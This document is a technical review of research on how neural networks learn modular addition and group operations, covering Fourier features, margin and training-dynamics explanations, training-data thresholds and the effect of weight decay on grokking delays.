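A network can add modulo p with many different sets of weights, including lookup tables that use no Fourier features, so the existence of a Fourier solution does not explain why training finds one. Some researchers argue that Fourier features are the best solution by some measure, such as the largest gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest for weights of a given size. Others argue that Fourier features grow fastest from small random weights, whether or not they are the best solution.

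### The largest margin

A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all input pairs, between the correct answer's score and the highest score of a wrong answer. Larger weights give a larger margin, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same total size. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out which weights give the largest margin on the complete addition table. Their network has squared activations, no biases, and separate input weights for x and y.

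The result depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues take the Euclidean length of each neuron's vector of 3p weights, cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root of the total. This norm is unusual, since ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. It suits this network because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so splitting a neuron into two smaller copies with the same combined output leaves the norm unchanged but increases the sum of squares.

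The theorem applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 384 for p = 97. When such a network has the largest possible margin, each neuron has a single frequency. The neuron's three waves have equal heights, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases, as in Gromov's hand-written weights. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies also appears in at least one neuron.

The proof first replaces the highest wrong score with the average wrong score. Averaged over the table, one neuron's contribution to the margin is then proportional to

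$$\sum_{k \neq 0} \hat u(k)\,\hat v(k)\,\hat w(-k),$$

where $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ are the Fourier coefficients of its weights for x, for y and for the answer. Each term is a product of three strengths, but the size limit applies to the sum of their squares. Dividing a neuron evenly between two frequencies multiplies each strength by 0.71 and each product by 0.35, so the two products together reach only 71 percent of what one frequency achieves.

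This argument alone would allow all neurons to share the same frequency, but the margin depends on the worst case. With a single frequency, as in the smallest hand-written networks, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. Using all frequencies in equal amounts makes its score clearly higher than that of every wrong answer.

Morwani and colleagues use an earlier theorem to connect the margin to training. As the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the weights that minimize cross-entropy plus the penalty approach the largest margin. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss and does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches it. In experiments with the cubic norm, gradient descent did approach the predicted margin, and each neuron used almost purely one frequency. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically held about 90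 percent of the power in a neuron's input weights.

The prediction that all frequencies appear agrees with McCracken and colleagues' results for networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only a few frequencies, but the theorem does not cover transformers.

Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for groups whose irreps can all be written with real numbers. Each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single irrep, and every nontrivial irrep appears if the group's characters satisfy a further condition, which holds for the symmetric groups up to $S_5$. For $S_5$, the proof needs 1,190 neurons. The theorem does not cover Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks, which were much narrower and usually learned only two irreps.

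### Exact solutions built from parts

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian) studies the squared error instead of the margin, for two-layer networks with squared activations on commutative group tasks. Writing the weights as sums of waves separates the loss into one part per frequency. Each part rewards neurons whose three waves share that frequency and penalizes combinations that leave unwanted waves in the output. Every term depends on the weights only through sums over neurons, in which each neuron contributes a product of three coefficients.

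This makes it possible to add and multiply whole networks. Placing two networks side by side adds their sums. Pairing every neuron of one with every neuron of the other, and multiplying their coefficients, multiplies the sums. If one small network makes half of the unwanted sums zero and another makes the other half zero, their product makes all of them zero, because each is multiplied by zero. The wanted sum is 1 in both networks, so it is also 1 in the product.

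Tian multiplies a three-neuron part by a two-neuron part to get an exact solution with six neurons per frequency, the same number as in the exact construction described earlier. For odd p, a smaller mixed solution uses six neurons at one frequency and four at each of the others, or 2p in total. Multiplying two networks of p neurons each in the same way gives a network that memorizes the table. At p = 97, the three solutions have 288, 194 and 9,409 neurons.

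Tian then trained networks with 512 neurons on 90 percent of the table, using moduli of 23, 71 and 127 and a little weight decay. Most frequencies ended up with four or six active neurons, and about 95 percent of these sets of neurons matched the constructions. Among the matches, the share of four-neuron solutions rose from 47 percent modulo 23 to 83 percent modulo 127.

Weight decay may explain why training tends to reach small solutions. If a large exact solution is the product of a smaller exact solution and another network, Tian proves that a zero-loss path connects the two solutions. Weight decay can then shrink the network without increasing the loss. Tian does not prove that such a path leads away from the memorizing solution. Some algebraically possible exact solutions never appeared in training, so knowing which solutions are possible is not enough to predict which one a network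 reaches.

### Competition inside a neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. He et al. track how each frequency grows when a network with squared activations and shared input weights trains on the complete table. They assume infinitely small training steps and starting weights so small that every answer has nearly the same probability. Under these conditions, neurons do not influence one another, nor do the frequencies within a neuron.

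For one frequency, let r be the height of the neuron's input wave and s the height of its output wave. Let φ and ψ be their phases. In a trained neuron the output phase is twice the input phase, so D = 2φ − ψ measures the mismatch. The three quantities change as follows:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 2p\,rs\cos D, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = p\,r^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -p\left(4s + \frac{r^2}{s}\right)\sin D.$$

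(He and colleagues print a minus sign before r²/s, but their separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.)

The waves grow fastest when D is 0, stop growing when it is 90 degrees, and shrink beyond that. D moves toward 0 from any starting point except exactly 180 degrees. Higher waves grow and align faster.

Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start with equal heights, one with D = 0 and the other with D = 90 degrees. Solving the equations gives the following output heights, relative to the start. One unit of time is 1 divided by p times the starting height.

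| Time | Height, first frequency | Height, second frequency | Mismatch, second frequency | Ratio of heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90° | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.26 | 21° | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4° | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 21.5 | 3.3 | 0.8° | 6.5 |
| 0.62 | 155 | 3.8 | 0.5° | 41 |

By time 0.5 the second frequency's wave is almost aligned, but the first's is already twice as high. From then on, each wave grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its height, so the higher wave grows four times as fast and the ratio between them increases. If growth were proportional to height, the ratio would stay at 2. A wave that starts out higher gains the same advantage as one that starts out better aligned.

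He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's starting heights and phases are its ticket. They prove that when the starting heights are equal, the frequency with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability. Because each neuron starts with its own random weights, different neurons settle on different frequencies. The random phases remain evenly spread in the limit of infinite width, which lets the unwanted waves cancel.

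The growth and margin explanations are similar. While the weights are small, lowering the cross-entropy is approximately the same as raising the correct answer's lead over the average score, and Morwani and colleagues' margin proof uses essentially the same lead. However, the growth explanation doesn't require a special norm, and it describes neurons that specialize long before the loss reaches its minimum.

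Its equations become inaccurate once some neurons are large enough to change the network's predictions. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dormant neurons, whose weights are still tiny, from active ones. In He and colleagues' summary of this account, Fourier features emerge from maximizing a utility function over the dormant neurons and minimizing a cost function over the active ones. Learning then proceeds in steps, because each newly active neuron changes the errors left for the dormant ones to reduce. Marchetti and colleagues used the same framework to study sequences of group elements.

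### From frequencies to irreps

In June 2026, He and colleagues extended the growth analysis to every finite group. Their network has squared activations and separate weights for the left and right inputs, and it trains on the complete Cayley table. In the first stage of training, each neuron's weight vectors change direction but not length, while a small constant factor keeps the outputs small. In the second stage, the directions stay fixed and the factor grows.

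He and colleagues prove that, from almost every random initialization, each neuron keeps one nontrivial irrep and its conjugate. The conjugate is necessary because the weights are real. On $\mathbb{Z}_p$, the irrep and its conjugate correspond to the frequencies $k$ and $p - k$.

Each of the neuron's three lists of weights has a matrix of coefficients for this irrep, and all three matrices become rank one. A rank-one matrix is a column multiplied by a row. For the six-dimensional irrep of $S_5$, this reduces each matrix from 36 free numbers to 11. The layers also align, so that the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. For one-dimensional irreps, this alignment means that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

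The proof treats training as gradient ascent on an energy, which sums over all irreps how well the output matrix matches the product of the input matrices. The gradient is also zero at some points where a neuron mixes irreps or has matrices of higher rank. Many of these points are saddles, where the energy still increases in some direction. The rest attract only a set of starting weights that has probability zero, so training from a random start almost surely avoids all these points.

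For single neurons, the starting weights seem to matter more than the maximum energy each irrep allows. A neuron can reach a higher energy with a low-dimensional irrep than with a high-dimensional one, yet in the experiments on $S_4$, neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps more often. He et al. attribute this to the random starting weights, in which the squared strength of an irrep is typically proportional to its dimension.

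This evidence does not rule out the margin explanation, because Morwani and colleagues' maximum-margin networks on $S_5$ also use more neurons for larger irreps. The preference also does not hold for every network. The largest irrep of $S_5$ never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' narrow ReLU networks, where the number of neurons a complete circuit needs may matter more.

The theorem also leaves the coset pattern unexplained, because it does not restrict which column and row a neuron ends up with.

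He and colleagues prove other results only for commutative groups. For these groups, a neuron is equally likely to settle on any nontrivial irrep, and the phases are uniform. A sufficiently wide network also gives the correct answer the highest score on every pair, through the flawed indicator function described earlier. The competition suppresses the losing irreps exponentially fast, at rates they derive explicitly. For non-commutative groups, they assume perfect accuracy in their theorem about the second stage, and their experiments support this assumption.

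### Where the waves come from

Both analyses by He and colleagues write the weights as waves or irreps from the start, so they assume the right building blocks. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training data. They examine which statistics of the data enter the gradient while the weights are small.

Knowing x alone does not help predict x + y, since every answer is equally likely. The main driving term therefore depends on the joint probabilities of y and the answer for a given x. These form a p × p matrix, with 1/p where the answer is x + y and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a list of p numbers by this matrix shifts the list by x places and divides each number by p.

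Shifts give the same result in any order, so they share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists that a shift only multiplies by a number. If a shift by one place multiplies a list by ω, then p shifts multiply it by $\omega^p$. But p shifts also return every entry to its original place, so $\omega^p = 1$ and the list is one of the p waves. The growth equations separate by frequency when written in terms of these waves.

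The driving term is proportional to the curvature of the activation function at zero, so a linear activation could not start this process. This is consistent with the earlier finding that trained networks need an activation with an even part.

Wang and colleagues also describe weight decay as a threshold, since a frequency survives only if it grows quickly enough from its random start. They tested this by training a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on 80 percent of the table, with a tenth of those answers randomized. At a moderate weight decay, most neurons shrank toward zero. The few that grew each had a dominant frequency, and their growth came mainly from correctly labeled examples.

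If the waves reflect a symmetry of the table, a model may not need hidden neurons to learn the rule. In *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found grokking on modular arithmetic in kernel machines, which predict from similarities between inputs and do not use backpropagation. They adjusted the similarities using the average gradient outer product, a matrix that shows which input directions most affect the predictions. This adjustment lets a kernel machine learn features, which a network in the kernel regime does not do.

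This result shows that the lottery mechanism, in which frequencies compete inside a neuron, cannot be a general requirement for grokking, although it may explain how a neural network learns Fourier features. Feature learning is a more plausible common cause of grokking.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorems of Morwani and colleagues, like those of He and colleagues, assume training on the complete table. They can explain the form of the features but not, by themselves, why a network is correct on entries withheld from training. When He and colleagues trained a network on 75 percent of the table modulo 23, they saw a noisier version of the same competition between frequencies. By the time the network had memorized its training set, a leading frequency had begun to emerge in each neuron, and weight decay later removed the remnants of the others.

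Wang and colleagues estimate the error that missing and wrong entries add to the gradient. This error averages to zero over random training sets, and its typical size falls as the modulus or the training fraction grows. However, their bound does not guarantee that the error is smaller than the driving term. For activations with a linear part, such as GELU, part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the weights, while the driving term shrinks with their square. Very small starting weights, which the theory needs, could therefore make the error larger relative to the driving term.

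Tiny starting weights do not seem necessary in practice. In their main experiments on modular addition, He and colleagues used a standard random initialization, rescaled for stability, and the neurons still developed single frequencies. Their theorem for general groups describes the end point of training on an approximate loss. However, their proof that training on the true loss stays close to the approximate path covers only a limited time, so it does not establish where training on the true loss ends.

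Squared activations simplify the proofs but can make training harder. In He and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, they often made training unstable because neurons compete with one another, much as frequencies compete within a neuron. A few neurons with well-aligned phases outgrow the rest and dominate the output. The June analysis avoids this by fixing the lengths of the weight vectors.

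ReLU networks train more reliably, but their frequencies are less pure. He et al. calculate that a ReLU neuron is also pushed toward multiples of its main frequency. This push falls off with the square of the multiple, so at three times the main frequency it is on the order of a ninth of the main push. One neuron that started with only frequency 1 had small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights after 30,000 steps. These extra frequencies may account for some of the impurity Morwani et al. measured in their ReLU network.

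## How much of the table must a network see?

A network must see a minimum share of the table before it can learn the rest. Below this threshold, it memorizes its training set and stays near chance on withheld entries, even after long training. Just above the threshold, it generalizes after a long delay, as the OpenAI transformer did on $S_5$. With much more data, the delay disappears. The threshold depends on the network and the optimizer as well as the rule. For modular addition, theory and experiments suggest that the required share falls as the modulus grows.

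### Measured thresholds

Gromov's two-layer network learned addition modulo 97 from 49 percent of the table, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. Its weights showed no wave pattern while it was memorizing. The test loss peaked just before the network began to generalize, then fell. When the training fraction was too small, the loss stayed at its peak. Regularization and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW generally lowered the fraction needed to generalize. Momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, seemed to play a major role.

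Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the threshold for cyclic groups of many sizes and for products of cyclic groups. The networks had two layers and a width of 2,048, and Tian averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Test accuracy jumped from near zero to near 100 percent within a narrow range of training fractions, and this range moved down as the group grew. In other runs by Tian, the training settings decided the outcome:

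| Task | Training fraction | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 71 | 40% | Weight decay 0.0002 | Generalizes late |
| Addition mod 71 | 40% | No weight decay | Does not generalize |
| Addition mod 127 | 20% | Adam, learning rate 0.001 or 0.002 | Learns Fourier features |
| Addition mod 127 | 20% | Adam, learning rate 0.005 | Memorizes |

Chance also plays a part, so Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often training succeeds over several runs. The network was a transformer with only 11,856 weights, trained with AdamW. Its inputs were digits from 0 to 9, and a run counted as a success if accuracy on withheld examples reached 70 percent. Rules with four inputs have 10,000 possible questions:

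| Rule | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd mod 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd mod 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Ootani then repeated the 20 percent condition with ten runs per rule. Modulo 10, four runs succeeded on ab + cd and three on (a + b)(c + d), so the apparent difference between the rules nearly disappeared. Modulo 8, all ten runs succeeded on each rule. Ootani concludes that the threshold depends more on the number of possible answers than on the form of the rule.

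Part of this effect may instead come from duplicate questions. Modulo 7, the digits 0 and 7 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 8, and 2 and 9. The 10,000 questions therefore reduce to 2,401 different ones, and a given training set covers a larger share of them. The number of answers also cannot explain Ootani's results for ab + c at a training fraction of 30 percent, where all ten runs succeeded modulo 6 and none did modulo 5.

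Ootani's threshold rises with the modulus, but Tian's falls. The results are compatible because Ootani kept the number of questions fixed, while Tian's tables grow with the square of the modulus.

A small training fraction can make a task look impossible for a network. Ootani's transformer failed to learn ab + cd modulo 10 in all ten runs when trained on about 8 percent of the questions, but it learned the rule from 40 percent. In another comparison, a single network failed in all ten runs, while two networks that each handled part of the rule succeeded in all ten with the same amount of data. Each had a much smaller table to cover, and Ootani attributes their success to memorizing these tables.

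Even the random seed does not fully determine the outcome. Ootani compared 300 pairs of runs that differed only in the number of processor threads, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors. In 49 pairs, one run succeeded and the other failed, although the overall success rate did not change detectably. A threshold based on one run per setting is therefore only a rough estimate.

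### Why fixed features need a constant share

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer an explanation for the memorization phase. They prove that a network in the kernel regime needs a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large p is. Their network has two layers, squared activations and no biases, and they study two versions of modular addition:

- In classification, an example is a pair (x, y), and the network chooses among p answers. There are $p^2$ examples.
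- In regression, an example is a triple (x, y, z). The target is p if x + y = z modulo p and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. There are $p^3$ examples.

One classification example contains as much information as p regression examples, because it settles which of the p possible values of z is correct.

The proof starts from a symmetry. With one-hot inputs and random starting weights, nothing distinguishes the number 3 from the number 8 before training. Shuffling the labels for x, for y and for the answers shuffles the result of training in the same way, on average over the starting weights. Methods with this property are called permutation-equivariant. For such a method, addition is exactly as hard to learn as any shuffled version of the addition table.

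A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to its n training examples, using a similarity function fixed before it sees any data. In regression, all its possible predictions therefore lie in a space of at most n dimensions that does not depend on the targets. For the method to predict most of the shuffled tables well, this one space would have to contain good approximations to them.

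Counting dimensions shows why a small space cannot do this. Subtracting the average from the regression target leaves a function that averages to zero along each of the three coordinates. Functions of this kind fill a space of $(p-1)^3$ dimensions, and the shuffled tables are spread evenly over it. On average, n dimensions can capture at most a share

$$\frac{n}{(p-1)^3}$$

of their variance, so n must be of order $p^3$. In classification, each training pair contributes p dimensions. The share is then at most $np/(p-1)^3$, and n must be of order $p^2$.

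For p = 113, a training fraction of 30 percent is 3,831 of the 12,769 pairs. By this count, a kernel method can capture at most 31 percent of the variance on average. A lookup table that gives every answer the same score on unseen pairs captures 30 percent, so the kernel method can hardly improve on memorization in squared error.

The result does not directly limit accuracy. If every output were a tenth of its correct value, the squared error would be large, but the correct answer would still have the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy.

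They also prove, for regression, that a network in the kernel regime can fit its training set perfectly if its width is of order n/p, up to a logarithmic factor. The kernel regime can thus produce the first phase of grokking, in which training results are perfect but test results are poor. Measurements on two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer support this account, because the similarities defined by the network's gradients changed little until the network had fitted its training data, and much more afterwards.

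The symmetry still holds after a network leaves the kernel regime, but the network's hidden features now depend on the answers in the training set, so its predictions no longer have to lie in a space fixed in advance.

### Why small weights reduce the requirement

Mohamadi and colleagues' positive results apply to networks that fit their training data while their largest weight stays small. They chose this condition because earlier work suggests that AdamW's form of weight decay limits the largest weight.

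For regression, they first construct a solution from waves with 8p neurons in which no weight exceeds 1, whatever the value of p. They then show that networks with such a limit on their weights cannot fit random targets on a large set of triples. If one of them fits the true targets on that many triples, it has probably captured the rule. The test error, relative to a network that always outputs zero, is at most of order

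$$\frac{p^2}{n}\log^3 n.$$

Slightly more than $p^2$ of the $p^3$ triples are therefore enough, a share of about 1/p.

For the classification proof, Mohamadi and colleagues take the network's margin on the training set and divide it by the cube of the largest weight, so that scaling up the weights cannot increase it. They then imagine adding random noise to all the weights. A network with a large margin keeps its answers despite the noise, so its weights need only be roughly right. This limits how much detail about particular training examples they can store. For a network of width h with normalized margin γ that fits its training data, the share of wrong answers on the whole table is at most of order

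$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\left(\frac{h^2}{\gamma}\right)^{1/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The wave solution shows that h and γ can both be of order p, which turns the expression into $\sqrt{p^{5/3}/n}$. Somewhat more than $p^{5/3}$ pairs are then enough, and their share of the table shrinks as $p^{-1/3}$.

Neither theorem proves that gradient descent finds a network of this kind. Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether it does for several values of p, using a tiny penalty on the largest weight. In classification they trained on $2p^{5/3}$ pairs. The networks generalized and, as the theory requires, their largest weight did not grow with p. The theorems give amounts of data that are sufficient, so a network might succeed with less.

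### Bounds closer to p

Tian obtains a smaller requirement by asking when individual features survive the removal of table entries. Early in feature learning, each neuron's weights climb an energy function that measures how strongly the neuron's output relates to the answers. On the complete table, with squared activations, a neuron at any peak of this function contains a single irrep (or an irrep and its conjugate), which for modular addition means a Fourier feature. Removing entries distorts the function and can destroy its peaks.

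Tian proves that the peaks for irreps of dimension d remain with high probability if the training set contains on the order of $d^2 M \log M$ random pairs, where M is the size of the group. For modular addition d is 1, so about $M \log M$ pairs are enough, which is a fraction of about $\log M / M$ of the full table. The measured thresholds closely followed this curve.

The theorem guarantees that generalizing peaks exist, but training may still reach others. Tian found that generalizing and memorizing peaks can both exist at intermediate training fractions, as for addition modulo 127 with 20 percent of the table. In that case, the memorizing solutions had much higher energy. A small learning rate kept the neurons near the Fourier peaks, which generalize, while a large one let them move to the memorizing peaks. Tian's account also explains "ungrokking", which Varma and colleagues reported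 in 2023. A network that has generalized can return to memorization if it continues training on a smaller dataset, because this changes the peaks.

Huang and Li instead count the functions a network can represent. For a two-layer network of width N that fits its training data, their bound is of order Np examples, up to logarithmic factors. Since two sine neurons can add modulo p, a sine network of constant width needs only about p examples. The bound is of little use for ordinary wide networks. With p = 97 and N = 500, Np is 48,500, about five times the number of pairs in the table.

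Huang and Li also prove a lower bound of order p for methods that treat the answer labels as interchangeable, as most standard training methods do. Part of the reason is that such methods cannot tell apart answers that never occur in training.

For p = 113, the formulas compare as follows:

| Quantity | Pairs | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 12,769 | 100% |
| Nanda and colleagues' training set | 3,831 | 30% |
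| $p^{5/3}$ | about 2,640 | 21% |
| $p \ln p$ | about 534 | 4.2% |
| $p$ | 113 | 0.9% |

The bounds in the last three rows omit constant factors, and some also omit logarithms, so they do not predict actual thresholds. In Tian's experiment modulo 127, the outcome still depended on the learning rate with 3,225 pairs, about five times M ln M. For p = 113, multiplying p ln p by five would raise it from 534 to 2,670, slightly more than $p^{5/3}$. The formulas are more informative about how the threshold changes with p. Between p = 113 and p = 1,009, the share of the table falls from 21 to 10 percent for $p^{5/3}$, and from 4.2 to 0.7 percent for p ln p.

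Counting the possible tables gives a minimum number of training pairs with no hidden constant. Suppose a learner knows that the table is addition modulo 113 but not which symbol stands for which number. Relabeling both inputs and the answers gives about $10^{547}$ different tables. Each training pair reveals one of 113 possible answers, so any method needs at least 267 pairs to distinguish all these tables.

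### Which pairs matter

Two training sets of the same size can differ greatly in how much a network can learn from them. A network with one-hot inputs cannot learn how to handle a number that never appears in its training set. With 534 random pairs modulo 113, on average about one number is missing from the first position, one from the second, and one from the answers. With 3,831 pairs, or 30 percent of the table, such gaps are practically impossible, so they cannot explain thresholds near that level.

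The training pairs must also have a variety of answers. Tian proves that if they all have the same answer, the energy function's only local maxima are memorizing ones. With a power activation such as the square, a neuron at such a maximum responds to a single pair, while with ReLU its response is spread over many.

Huang and Li's networks receive only a count of each number, so the mirrored pairs (x, y) and (y, x) are the same input. For such a network, a random 30 percent of the table contains 51 percent of all distinct questions. A network with separate weights for x and y has to learn from the data that order doesn't matter, which is why keeping mirrored pairs together prevented generalization in the experiment by Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues.

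*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) describes a more extreme case in kernel machines that adjust how they measure similarity during training. Modulo 61, these machines reached 100 percent test accuracy when trained on a random half of the table. When they were trained on more than 98 percent of the table, every pair except the 61 of the form (a, a), their test accuracy was 0 percent.

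Moving one random pair from the training set to the test set raised the accuracy of a machine with a Gaussian kernel to 98 percent. A machine with a quadratic kernel reached 62 percent after 100 moves and 91 percent after 200. Moving any number of pairs together with their mirror images did not help.

The explanation lies in the changes to a pair that leave its sum the same. One can swap the two numbers, or add k to one and subtract k from the other. Combining a swap with such a shift gives p reflections,

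$$(a, b) \mapsto (b - k,\; a + k),$$

and each pair is its own image under exactly one of them, the one with k = b − a. Pairs of the form (a, a) are their own images when k is 0.

If the training set contains the mirror image of each of its pairs, the machine learns only that reflection. It can then copy the answer for (3, 8) from (8, 3), but (5, 5) is its own mirror image, so there is no other pair to copy from. Removing one pair leaves its partner unmatched and breaks the symmetry of the training set. Tomàs and colleagues tested this explanation by building a single reflection into the machine's starting features and training it on a random half of the table modulo 29. It answered a withheld pair correctly exactly when the pair's mirror image was in the training set.

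A random training set almost never has this symmetry, so the result does not explain ordinary thresholds. It does show that a training fraction close to 100 percent does not guarantee generalization. Even when only one pair was withheld, the machine got that pair wrong, because every pair is its own image under some reflection. These results are experimental and cover only kernel machines. Tomàs and colleagues also found that different starting features could restore generalization on the same data.

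### Completing a table from very few entries

In *Open Problem*, Huh (2026) asks whether a method can provably complete the Cayley table of any group of n elements from about n log n random entries. For $S_5$, n ln n is about 575, or 4 percent of the table's 14,400 entries. Tian's theorem does not settle the question, because the number of entries it requires also grows with the square of the irrep's dimension, d. For a four-dimensional irrep of $S_5$, $d^2 n \ln n$ is about 9,200 entries.

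The problem resembles matrix completion, which fills in a matrix's missing numbers by assuming that its rows are combinations of a few basic patterns. The rows of a Cayley table lack this linear redundancy, so standard matrix-completion theory requires more entries than the $n^2$ in the table. A group's regularity comes from the rule (ab)c = a(bc), which relates entries in different parts of the table.

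Huh's question concerns a particular model. It assigns three n × n matrices to each element, one for each role the element can play in ab = c, and gives each triple the score

$$T_{abc} = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}(A_a B_b C_c).$$

The target is 1 if ab = c and 0 otherwise. Training also penalizes sharpness, which measures how quickly the error rises when the matrices change slightly. Huh and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for a complete table, this penalty is at least $3n^2$. It reaches that value only if the table belongs to a group, up to relabeling of the rows, columns and entries. The matrices then form the group's regular representation, which records how multiplying by each element rearranges the group.

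In experiments, the model completed tables from few entries. The open problem is to prove that, with about n log n random entries, the matrices that minimize the error plus the penalty give the correct full table with high probability. Such a proof would still leave open whether gradient descent finds that minimum, and whether an ordinary two-layer network could complete the table from so few entries.

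## What do weight decay, initialization and network size change?

Networks trained on the same data can either stop at memorization or go on to learn the whole table, depending on weight decay, the size of the starting weights and the number of neurons. Weight decay has the clearest effect, because it penalizes large weights and the general rule usually needs smaller weights than a lookup table does. Some networks generalize without any weight decay, though, so researchers disagree about whether it causes grokking or only makes it faster and more reliable.

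### Why weight decay favors the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues, in *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), describe grokking as a competition between two circuits in one network, one that memorizes the training set and one that computes the rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger scores for the same weight norm. If the circuit that computes the rule is more efficient but is learned more slowly, the network memorizes first and switches to the rule later.

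A simplified calculation shows how the switch can happen. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight quadruples the scores, so each circuit produces a fixed score q per unit of squared norm. Let g be the amount by which the loss falls when the correct score rises by one unit. Under gradient descent with weight decay λ, the circuit's weights then grow at the relative rate 2qg − λ. The network memorizes, the loss falls, and g falls with it until the memorizing circuit stops growing, at $2 q_{\text{mem}}\, g = \lambda$. At that moment the general circuit's weights grow at the rate

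$$\lambda\left(\frac{q_{\text{gen}}}{q_{\text{mem}}} - 1\right).$$

If the general circuit is twice as efficient as the memorizing circuit, this rate is λ. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and λ = 1, the general circuit's weights grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 steps. As it becomes dominant, g falls further and the memorizing circuit decays.

In this calculation, the strength of weight decay sets only the speed of the change. The direction depends on which circuit is more efficient, which in turn depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

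Their experiments supported this. Networks returned to memorization, or ungrokked, when the dataset was smaller than the critical size, and the strength of weight decay made little difference to their final test accuracy. Near the critical size, some networks' test accuracy rose late and only partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

The efficiency argument assumes the two circuits exist. He et al. instead look at single neurons and divide grokking into three stages. In the first, the network memorizes its training set through the noisy competition between frequencies described earlier. In the next two, it generalizes as weight decay removes the leftover noise and refines the features into clean waves.

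During memorization, the network fits common pairs before rare ones. Because it shares its weights between x and y, a pair counts twice in the loss if both orders are in the training set. With 75 percent of the table in the training set, about 56 percent of pairs of different numbers count twice, 38 percent count once and 6 percent are missing. Weight sharing also lets the network answer about 72 percent of the withheld entries by memorization alone, because the training set contains the same pairs in reverse order. Only the remaining entries test whether it has learned addition.

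### How long the delay lasts

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the delay. It follows from the arithmetic of weight decay. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so the squared norm of the weights shrinks by the factor (1 − ηλ)², or about $e^{-2\eta\lambda}$. If the squared norm is $V_{\text{mem}}$ when the network has memorized and $V_{\text{post}}$ when it has generalized, and nothing else changes it in between, the number of steps is

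$$T = \frac{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

Truong and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers trained with AdamW on half of the addition table, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Modulo 53, the squared norm fell from 5,366 to 188. The ratio is 28.5, its logarithm is 3.35, and dividing by 0.002 gives about 1,680 steps. The measured delay was 2,086. Their results for four of the seven moduli, averaged over seven runs each, were:

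| Modulus | Squared norm at memorization | Squared norm after generalization | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 67 | 5,456 | 220 | 1,610 | 1,715 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

The formula predicts the order of the delays correctly, and the correlation between predicted and measured delays over all 49 runs was 0.91. It predicts their relative sizes much less accurately. From modulus 53 to 127, the predicted delay falls by 40 percent, while the measured delay falls by 72 percent.

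For multiplication modulo 97, the norms were 9,622 and 394, which gives a predicted delay of about 1,600 steps, only a fifth longer than for addition. The measured delay was 3,320 steps, three and a half times as long as the one measured for addition. This difference between the two operations is odd because multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols relabeled.

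Truong and colleagues also varied the weight decay for addition modulo 97, with ten runs per setting:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalized | Mean steps to generalize | Squared norm at memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – |

The formula works fairly well for weight decay λ between 0.1 and 1. Under the formula, the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio should always be 500, and the measured values run from 625 down to 434. The failures at 0.01 are weak evidence against it, because those runs lasted 15,000 steps and the formula gives a delay of roughly 100,000 for a norm ratio like those in the successful runs. At 2 and above, weight decay is so strong that the network can hardly fit the training set.

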